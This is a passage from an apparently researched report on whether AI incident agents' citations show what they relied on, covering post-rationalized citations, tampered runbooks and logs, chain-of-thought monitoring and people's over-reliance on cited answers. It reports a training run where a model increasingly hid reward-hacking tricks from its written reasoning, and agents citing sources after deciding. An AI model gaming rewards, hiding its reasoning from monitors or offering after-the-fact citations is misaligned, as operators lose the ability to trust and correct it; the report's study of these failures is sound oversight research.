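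A good record would include details that help separate these explanations. If the team restarted only half the servers and the other half recovered at the same time, the restart probably wasn't the reason. If the slowdown returned an hour later, the restart gave relief without removing the cause. Without such details, the March report shows only that a restart came before the recovery, and the operator should read it that way. Systems such as *STAIR* label past responses as successful or risky, and those labels are reliable only if whoever assigned them could tell what effect the response had.

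Zhao and colleagues warn that a stored mistake can also support the next one. If somebody closes today's ticket after the restart, the next search will return two incidents in which a restart "fixed" a full cache. They will look like independent confirmation, but the second restart happened only because of the report of the first.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

An outdated document contributed to an incident at Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Amazon said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Very little else is public about how it happened.

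The statement was a response to press reports about incidents at Amazon's shop. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times's report of four high-severity incidents within a week. In one, customers could not check out or see their account details and product prices for about six hours. According to the newspaper's own article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon attributed an outage of nearly six hours that month to an erroneous software deployment.

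On March 10, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss the problems. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive who oversees the shop's infrastructure, had sent a note asking staff to attend the normally optional meeting. The newspaper reported that the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, cites the newspaper's report that AI coding features were behind some of the outages.

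Roytburg writes that the Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody removed that reference before the meeting. Roytburg also relays an account from CNBC, which obtained internal documents. In that account, Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

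Amazon disputes much of this. Its statement says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. Amazon also denies that AWS, its cloud business, was involved or that the company introduced new approval requirements, and it says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. Amazon says that even in the wiki case the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blames its systems for letting an engineering team's user error have a broader impact than it should have.

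Whether Amazon's explanation is fair depends on what counts as the cause. A page went out of date, a tool drew bad advice from it, an engineer followed the advice, and nothing limited the damage. Amazon treats the missing limit as the cause. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition that an operator could have acted on, which would be the outdated page or the advice. The missing limit explains why the damage spread so far, but not why the engineer made the error. So Amazon could be right about its systems, and the AI tool's advice could still have set off the incident.

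Amazon hasn't disclosed what the advice was, how old the page was or which of the outages resulted. It is also unclear whether the engineer was responding to an incident or doing routine work. Most importantly for traceability, Amazon hasn't said whether the tool cited the wiki page or whether the engineer opened it. The case is good evidence that an outdated page can cause harm through an AI tool, but it can't count as a failure of citations because the tool may not have cited the page.

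The word "inferred" also leaves unclear whether the page contained the bad advice or the tool drew a conclusion that wasn't on the page. In the first case, a citation would have passed any test of correctness, and only someone who knew the system had changed could have objected. In the second, an engineer who read the page might have noticed the mismatch.

### How often runbooks are wrong or incomplete

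The most detailed figures on faulty runbooks are several years old. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *AutoTSG*, analysed 428 comments that Microsoft engineers had left on 394 troubleshooting guides over four months. At the time, the company had more than 50,000 such guides. The most common complaints were:

| Complaint | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 32% |
| Broken links | 13% |
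| Wrong or misleading information | 11% |
| Unclear or wordy text | 10% |
| Poor formatting or navigation | 10% |
| Empty page or placeholder text | 7% |
| Outdated content | 7% |

These are shares of comments, so they don't show that 7% of Microsoft's guides were outdated. People are also more likely to comment when something has gone wrong, and 367 of the 428 comments came with a thumbs-down.

Outdated content may well account for a larger share of complaints than reported. The researchers gave each comment one label and counted "steps didn't work" as wrong information. Steps often stop working because the system has changed, but an engineer in the middle of an incident may not know that. Some outdated pages will have drawn no complaint because readers followed them without noticing anything wrong.

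In an internal Microsoft survey that Shetty and colleagues cite, developers chose the quality and coverage of guides as the worst of 19 aspects of being on call. More recently, *FixItFlow* says that keeping guides up to date is an ongoing challenge as services change and unusual incidents turn up. It also notes that many incidents have a guide but coverage still has gaps.

Runbooks can still be useful, and an agent should not ignore them. In Shetty and colleagues' data on the two most serious classes of incident, engineers took about 13 hours on average to mitigate incidents linked to a guide and about 19 hours to mitigate the rest. That comparison probably overstates the guides' benefit, since teams tend to write them for familiar problems they already know how to fix.

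An outdated runbook is wrong in a different way from one that doesn't apply. The checkout runbook may be good advice for a cache that heavy traffic has filled, even though it's the wrong advice today. But if the team had replaced half of its cache servers last month and the runbook's restart command still listed only the old ones, the command would be incomplete in every incident, including those where a restart is the right remedy.

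Showing the date somebody last tried the procedure next to the citation would help. The operator could compare it with the dates of major changes to the service. For example, a runbook last tested before a server replacement needs another look before anyone runs its commands. The date of the last edit is less useful and can mislead, because someone may have corrected a spelling mistake yesterday on a page whose commands stopped working two years ago.

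### When someone has altered the source

People can also falsify sources on purpose. Someone with permission to edit a wiki, or with a stolen password, can change a step in a runbook. An agent that retrieves the page will then quote the false step accurately. People can tamper with telemetry (the logs and measurements a system produces about itself) too. Logs often contain text from outside users, and an intruder who controls a server can change what it reports.

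A citation makes such a change more dangerous. An operator might find an unsourced instruction to switch off a security check odd, but a link to the company's own runbook makes it look like an established procedure. A careful operator who compares the quotation with the page will find that they match.

The risk is greatest when the incident is an attack. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how security teams update their playbooks with what they learned from an incident. If an intruder still has access then, the team may base the new playbook on logs the intruder has altered, or the intruder may be able to edit the playbook directly.

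An operator needs information from outside the cited page to detect this kind of tampering, because reading the page more closely won't reveal it. That information could be the page's edit history, the name of the person who approved the last change, or a measurement from a separate system that the same intruder could not easily have reached.

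## Does a citation show what the model relied on?

An operator can confirm that a cited runbook is genuine, current and accurately quoted without learning whether it affected the recommendation. The agent in the checkout example may have chosen a restart because its training text contains a lot of advice to restart a full cache, and then found the shop's runbook to cite. The operator would see the same recommendation and link if the runbook had led the agent to choose the restart.

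### Three conditions for a faithful citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The second condition is citation correctness, so a citation can be correct without being faithful. The checkout runbook meets the first two conditions because the system retrieved it and it prescribes a restart for a full cache. Whether it meets the third depends on what the model would have written without it, which an operator can't find out by reading the runbook.

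Wallat and colleagues use a question about the capital of Germany to illustrate post-rationalization, in which the answer comes before the source. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that can answer without either document might cite the nightlife one because it contains the word "Berlin", and a careful reader would catch that. But if the model cited the first document, no reader could tell that the model hadn't needed it.

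Unless somebody trained the model on the shop's documents, it can't have learned the shop's private runbook in training. The idea of a restart could still easily come from its general training on caches. But if the recommended command lists the names of the shop's cache servers, the model must have taken those names from its prompt. Even then, the model may have arrived at a restart first and taken only the command from the runbook.

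### Moving a citation with a few words

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested whether they could get a model to cite a document that didn't support its answer. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone couldn't support the answer, so they took a citation to that document as a sign that the model was matching words.

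The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the runs, about a third of the total, in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The figure measures how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, and nobody alters documents this way in ordinary use. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document as well as the original.

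Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with tighter rules. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer, added them to a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

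Khan and Bhuyan also subtracted the rate at which the model would have cited the passage anyway:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage when it contains the planted words. The second, the control rate, is the share in which the model cites the passage without them. In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, the model's settings make its output deterministic, and the researchers chose a passage that the original answer did not cite for that sentence.

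The control matters more when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. On one dataset, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its new answer in all 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 (84%) with them, so planting the words made a citation to the passage 16 percentage points less likely. Without the control, the 84% would look like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the effect was +13 points. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so it is hard to know how much of their 55% the planted phrases caused.

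The main version gave these results:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Attr, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9 |

The highest rate is five times the lowest, so none of these numbers is a safe guess for a library of runbooks. Results could plausibly be worse for runbooks than for Wikipedia, because teams often write runbooks from a template. If a dozen pages contain the sentence "restart the affected servers", the team has in effect planted the same words in all of them.

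Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. None of them cited significantly more faithfully than the original model, which makes sense because their training rewarded correct final answers even when the agent cited the wrong passage. Across 12 comparisons with the original model, the only statistically significant difference was one in which R-Search was 3 points worse. The study could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller improvement.

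These experiments have several limits. Khan and Bhuyan's models have only 7 billion parameters, and all the tests used general-knowledge questions instead of live incidents. The search agents were trained to search for themselves but had to work from five fixed passages. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another explanation for their results. After the planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words, and the prompt required answers to come only from the passages, so a model that cites the altered passage may just be following instructions clumsily. The researchers haven't checked by hand how often each explanation is right.

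A citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful. A model that knew about Heath Ledger from its training could keep citing the passage about him only because it was the best match. So although the 14% on NQ shows that a trivial change to one document can move a citation without changing the answer, it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations.

Rewarding the citations themselves has more effect, but it may not make the model rely more on what it cites. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models to list their sources before reasoning from them. They rewarded the models for choosing the right documents and for passing another model's checks on their reasoning. On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the 7-billion-parameter model's "faithfulness" score rose from 58% to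 84%. But the judge based that score on whether the documents supported the claims and whether the reasoning was consistent. A model could pass by choosing an answer first and then building a consistent case for it from the right documents.

### Taking the runbook out

A removal test addresses the third condition more directly. Somebody takes the cited document out of the prompt, runs the model again and sees whether the recommendation changes. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the test has to compare rates over many runs:

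Effect of the runbook = P(restart | runbook in prompt) − P(restart | runbook removed)

Suppose the shop saved the agent's prompt from 14:20. An engineer later makes four versions of it and runs the model 20 times on each. The measurements stay the same throughout.

| Runbook | March report | Runs that recommend a restart |
|---|---|---|
| In | In | 19 of 20 |
| Removed | In | 18 of 20 |
| In | Removed | 18 of 20 |
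| Removed | Removed | 5 of 20 |

Removing only the runbook lowers the rate from 95% to 90%, which could easily be chance. Removing only the March report does the same. Removing both lowers the rate by 70 points. Either document is enough to produce the recommendation, so removing one changes little while the other is still there. An engineer who removed only one document at a time would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored both and that both citations were post-rationalizations.

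Wallat and colleagues expect that if someone alters the relevant part of a faithfully cited document, the model will either change its statement or reach the same one from other evidence or from memory. An unchanged recommendation therefore doesn't prove that a citation was unfaithful. The engineer has to remove documents in groups, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from eight for three documents to 1,024 for ten.

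If the model had recommended a restart in 18 of the 20 runs with neither document, the measurements and its general knowledge would have been enough to produce that recommendation. The operator would then learn very little from the two citations about where the advice came from.

Small effects take many runs to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an engineer would need about 140 runs of each version to be reasonably sure of noticing a fall from 95% to 85%. Nobody will do that during an incident, but a team could do it for its most-used runbooks when it sets up an agent or changes the model.

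The engineer could also edit the runbook, for example by replacing the restart with a switch to a standby cache. If the model then recommends the standby cache and cites the edited step, the runbook clearly influenced the recommendation. This is stronger evidence than removing text would give, since shortening the prompt could itself change the answer.

If an agent investigates in several steps, removing the runbook from only the final prompt may not remove its influence. The agent may have checked the cache's memory because of the runbook, and that reading would still be in the prompt. To test for this influence, the engineer would have to repeat the whole investigation without the runbook, using recorded data because the live system will have changed. The engineer would also have to keep the agent's search from returning other copies of the runbook's content, such as a guide that a model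 wrote from the same page.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran something close to a removal test on incident data. They asked six openly available models for the root cause of simulated failures in two cloud applications, and in some runs they withheld one type of data. Without metrics (regular measurements such as memory use), the models' accuracy at finding the faulty component typically fell by 7 to 15 points. Without logs, they were worse at identifying the type of fault.

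But withholding traces, the records of a request's path from one service to the next, often improved the diagnosis. The researchers noticed that models tended to focus on which service had called which and overlook other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. A citation to the traces could therefore accurately show what the agent relied on and still direct the operator to evidence that had misled it.

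### Reasoning failures that citations reveal or hide

Riddell and colleagues also identified 16 kinds of failure in the models' reasoning, which GPT-5 then used to label 3,073 of the investigations. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 investigations to check the labels. The models were weak by current standards. Even the best model named the right component and fault in 36% of cases on the easier application, with three guesses allowed, and in 9% on the harder one. The kinds of failure are therefore more useful here than how often they occurred.

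The table applies eight of them to the checkout incident. The study didn't involve citations, so the last column is an inference from the researchers' definitions.

| Failure | How it might look in the checkout incident | Would citations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | The agent reports payment errors that aren't in any log | Yes, there is no query that returns them |
| Arithmetic error | The agent miscounts the slow requests | Yes, the operator can repeat the count |
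| Events in the wrong order | The agent blames an error at 14:15 for a slowdown that began at 14:05 | Yes, if both links show the times |
| Symptom mistaken for source | The agent blames the cache because the cache is full | No, the links correctly show a full cache |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | The agent reads the memory figures and skips the release history | No, the links show only what it chose |
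| Anchoring | The agent settles on the cache at once and never tests another cause | No, every link supports the cache theory |
| Failure to update | The agent sees that memory began to climb at 14:00 but doesn't reconsider | No, unless it happens to cite that fact |
| Stalling | The agent keeps repeating the same memory query | No, the answer links to the query once |

Checking citations is a good way to catch false statements about the incident, but it won't reliably reveal a one-sided investigation, because an agent that looks only at the cache will still have accurate sources about the cache.

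Citations would hide the four failures that most clearly predicted a wrong diagnosis: anchoring, stalling, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. When one of these was present, the models were at least 45% less likely to be right about the faulty component or the type of fault. This association may not be causal, since a hard incident could lead to both the failure and the wrong answer.

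The comparison may also understate the harm from failures that citations would reveal. Each model had to give three hypotheses, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if any was right. A model could therefore invent evidence for its third guess and still get credit for its first. The researchers use this to explain why a couple of the failures seemed to go with better results.

The log of the agent's steps could reveal the four hidden failures, but reading it takes longer than opening two links.

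### Does the model's written reasoning fill the gap?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the checkout case, the model might write that the 14:00 release is suspicious but a restart is quicker, which would tell the operator far more than a link to the runbook. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehavior can be much more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also recommend this monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehavior and that future models may not reason so openly.

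*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about process from questions about influence. Whether the agent considered the release history is a question about process, which an operator can often answer from the log of the agent's queries. But the log doesn't record why the agent chose a restart, which is a question about influence. For that, the operator would have to rely on the model's own account, which may leave out the real reason. As the paper's title indicates, monitoring can fail even on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning.

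Earlier work by Xu and colleagues, cited by Khan and Bhuyan, found direct evidence of mismatches in two of the search agents from the planting test, Search-R1 and ReSearch. The agents' written reasoning did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers.

The outlook for this kind of monitoring worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined what changes this ability and how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models that predict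 text better in initial training can do more without written reasoning, and later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

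An incident agent's ability to work without written reasoning may matter more than deliberate concealment. A current model can easily recommend a restart for a full cache, so it may not need to write out any reasoning first. Any reasoning it does write could then be an afterthought, like a post-rationalized citation.

Training can make a model's written reasoning more or less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model sometimes used tricks to earn a reward without doing the task properly. It failed to mention the trick in 11.2% of these cases at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. This was not a production model, but a company that trained its incident agent to write reasoning that reviewers like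 could run into the same problem. The agent could stop writing down its doubts while still making bad recommendations.

Bakker and Anwar (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They rewarded models for writing reasoning that carries information about their own answers, without using a monitor to judge the reasoning. The reasoning became more consistent with the answers. Earlier training had made three models' reasoning less informative, and their reasoning also became easier to monitor.

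Operators may not get to see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what AI companies' documentation offered customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but hid the original text. Anthropic's interface could return the reasoning but omitted it by default for some models. A summary could leave out the remark about the 14:00 release even if the full reasoning included it.

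Written reasoning is still worth reading when available, mainly because it can give an operator grounds to reject a recommendation. If the model writes that it is ignoring the release to save time, the operator should stop the restart. The operator learns very little when the reasoning doesn't mention the release, and still needs to check the release history.

### Does it matter if the action is well supported?

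One could object that none of this should matter to an operator who has a good reason to act. A judge doesn't ask whether a lawyer found a precedent before or after thinking of the argument, because the judge can read the precedent. Similarly, if the runbook prescribes a restart, the conditions for it are met and the measurements are genuine, then the restart is justified however the model came up with it.

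For a single approval, this is largely right. An operator who checks the runbook's conditions will discover the recent release and refuse the restart, without needing to know whether the model relied on the runbook. Checking the release history is a better use of the operator's time than trying to work out why the model recommended the restart.

The argument depends on the operator making those checks. At three in the morning, an operator may see a link to the runbook and assume the agent worked through its preliminary steps. That assumption has no basis if the agent chose the restart first and added the link afterwards. An operator who checks less relies more on the citation being faithful. A large library makes this worse, because an agent looking for support after deciding will probably find a page that recommends almost any common action.

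The objection is much weaker when a team wants to predict what the agent will do next time. Suppose two agents have identical records. Each has handled 30 incidents with a full cache, none of them soon after a release. Each recommended a restart every time and cited the runbook, and the operators were right to approve. The first agent follows the runbook, while the second recommends a restart whenever cache memory passes 95% and then looks for a source to cite.

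The team now rewrites the runbook so that the restart step begins with a check for recent releases. At the next incident after a release, the first agent makes the check and recommends a rollback, while the second recommends a restart and cites the same runbook. The team could not have predicted this from the thirty well-supported approvals. Both agents would have qualified for autonomy under Microsoft's advice to grant it for patterns that operators consistently approve.

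Instead of relying on citations, a team could test the agents' behavior by replaying old incidents with a release added to the record or the runbook changed. That would distinguish the two agents and give better evidence than citations do. But replaying an incident with a changed runbook is still a test of faithfulness, because it measures whether the document affects the recommendation. Replays also cover only the changes somebody thought to try. For any other change, a team that expects to control its agent by editing runbooks is relying on the agent to follow them.

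## Do people check citations, and what do citations do to their trust?

The operator in the checkout example can find out about the 14:00 release by opening the full runbook and checking its conditions. But in experiments where checking an AI's sources was optional, people usually ignored them. The sources still affected which answers people accepted. They helped when they contradicted a wrong answer, but one study of physicians suggests that they can do harm when they seem to support one.

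### How often people look

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. About two thirds of them got answers with one or five citations, and could hover over a citation's bracketed number to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. The researchers counted this as checking, although an address alone can't confirm an answer. Of the 96 people who saw one citation per answer, 24 checked at least once, compared with 59 of the 101 who saw five.

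In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed each of 308 participants four answers with clickable sources and recorded their clicks. More than half (189) never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time. Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers. In a smaller study by the same researchers, in which 16 people talked through their reasoning on a video call, the rate was 64%. People may well check more when a researcher is watching.

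*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a more recent comparison of commercial chatbots, reports similar figures, with hover and click rates below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems with less accurate references.

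Checking sounds more common when people describe their own habits. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. These answers are compatible with the click rates, because someone who checks one answer in ten verifies "some of the time". One interviewee said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush. The surveys in which engineers call sources important should therefore not count as evidence that engineers open them.

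There is less evidence about professionals at work. Engineers who used the Log-Insight diagnostic system said they opened its evidence even when they trusted the conclusion, but their accounts don't measure how often they did so. The best experiment with professionals, described below, required them to assess every source, so it can't show how often they would have looked by choice.

### A small and uncertain rise in trust

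Ding and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five, and asked them to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Some participants saw random citations, which the researchers took from other people's searches and which had nothing to do with the participant's question. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, which was 0.27 less.

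The paper concludes that trust rose even when the citations were random, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a rise of 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes differences that could be due to chance look more certain than they are.

Much of the 0.27 gap between relevant and random citations probably came from differences between the groups or the questions they asked. Participants had to hover over a citation's number to tell whether it was random or relevant, and they did so for only about a tenth of the answers. Even if every checked answer had lost a full point, the average would have fallen by only 0.1. The researchers also found no drop in trust on the questions after a check. Differences between groups or questions could also account for part of the 0.39.

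People who checked citations trusted the answers less. The researchers expected this, because they see trust partly as a willingness not to monitor someone. But finding a poor source could also lower trust, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Warren and colleagues found even less of an effect in a much larger experiment. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The screenshot included source icons, a confidence rating, both sources and confident or doubtful wording, or none of these. People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator made no difference to their trust.

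Participants were also poor at spotting errors. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers recommended five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug. They had no links to click and no decision to make, so the experiment measured first impressions and can't show how people would have used working sources.

How often an AI cites sources is a poor guide to how accurate it is. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the models tested (84.7%) but the third-highest accuracy (93.7%). GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) and the fifth-highest accuracy (85.0%).

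A citation can also give a false impression of what the AI has read. One participant in Kim and colleagues' smaller study took a citation to imply that the information came from that source. But *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that five research systems mostly cited pages they had seen only in search results. Two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the model and the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened fewer than 4%. Incident agents may behave differently; the Kiro team's agent reads the whole playbook when it opens one.

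### Which answers people accept

Trust ratings matter less to an operator's employer than which recommendations the operator accepts. Kim and colleagues measured which of an AI's answers people accepted, in an experiment whose design and analysis they had registered in advance. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. An AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question. Participants didn't know that four of the suggestions were wrong. Each suggestion came alone, with three sources, with an explanation, or with both.

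| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row.)

Adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation instead raised acceptance of both. When the answer already had an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by only 2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6. Incident agents usually explain their recommendations, so the results for answers with explanations are the closer comparison.

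The best format depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as in the table but the AI was right 90% of the time, they would make the correct decision 74% of the time with explanations and sources, and 69% of the time with sources alone. A company that counted only correct decisions would therefore choose explanations and sources, even though people would then accept 77% of the wrong answers, compared with 68% with sources alone.

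Opening a source helped participants catch Theta's mistakes, but they still accepted most of them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the sources unopened and 20% when there were no sources. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long per question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who does.

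Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In written responses, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. But the checkout operator who opens the runbook at the restart instruction will find that it matches the agent's recommendation.

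*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw an AI assistant's answer and the medical texts it cited. They had to judge whether each source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they believed the answer, and could then change their own.

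The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the assistant's answers without citations, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement the citations produced. The researchers also looked separately at the cases where the physician and the assistant had disagreed and one of them was right:

| Starting point | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
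|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right | Physician switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong | Physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when none of the sources supported it, but when a source seemed to support it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had just assessed the source.

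The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers had support. Physicians whom the assistant had already persuaded might have judged its sources more generously, and questions with a misleading source might have been harder. Giving weight to apparent support was also reasonable, because the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. Still, this is the most worrying result here for anyone who relies on citations for oversight, because the physicians had done the checking that most people skip.

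### When checking is worth the effort

Researchers found similar problems with AI explanations before chatbots routinely cited sources. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that participants couldn't get the best results just by copying the AI. About 100 people in each group judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the phrases in a review that had most influenced the answer.

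On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. The explanation made little difference on average because it improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. It had the same two effects on the logic questions.

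Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose between solving a problem themselves, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it by weighing the effort against the benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. If checking takes as much effort as solving the problem, an explanation gives them little reason to do more than accept the answer. A common interpretation had been that people fix on the AI's answer, or trust anything that comes with an explanation.

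The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups, it also highlighted the route to that exit.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily. A written route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because it is tedious to follow. When the software turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

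These results fit the theory well, but whenever the AI was wrong in this experiment, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully would find the mistake. Mistakes can be harder to find when the AI cites a runbook, because an accurate quotation can support a wrong action without any visible flaw.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalized the idea, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They classified 29 earlier results, including those from the maze study. In five, the explanation made verification possible, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did better than either alone only three times, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. Fok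 and Weld judged which explanations "enabled verification" after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

For a single decision, they consider faithfulness less important than whether people can check the answer. For example, people can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, however the AI reached its answer. Highlighted phrases aren't enough to confirm that a film review is positive overall, because the phrases the AI left out may matter more.

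Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They predict that showing the route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because a person can see that the route works but not that it is the shortest. They predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. The checkout operator has a similar problem. A link to the full-cache runbook confirms that a restart is one documented remedy, but the operator needs to compare it with a rollback to see that a rollback would be better.

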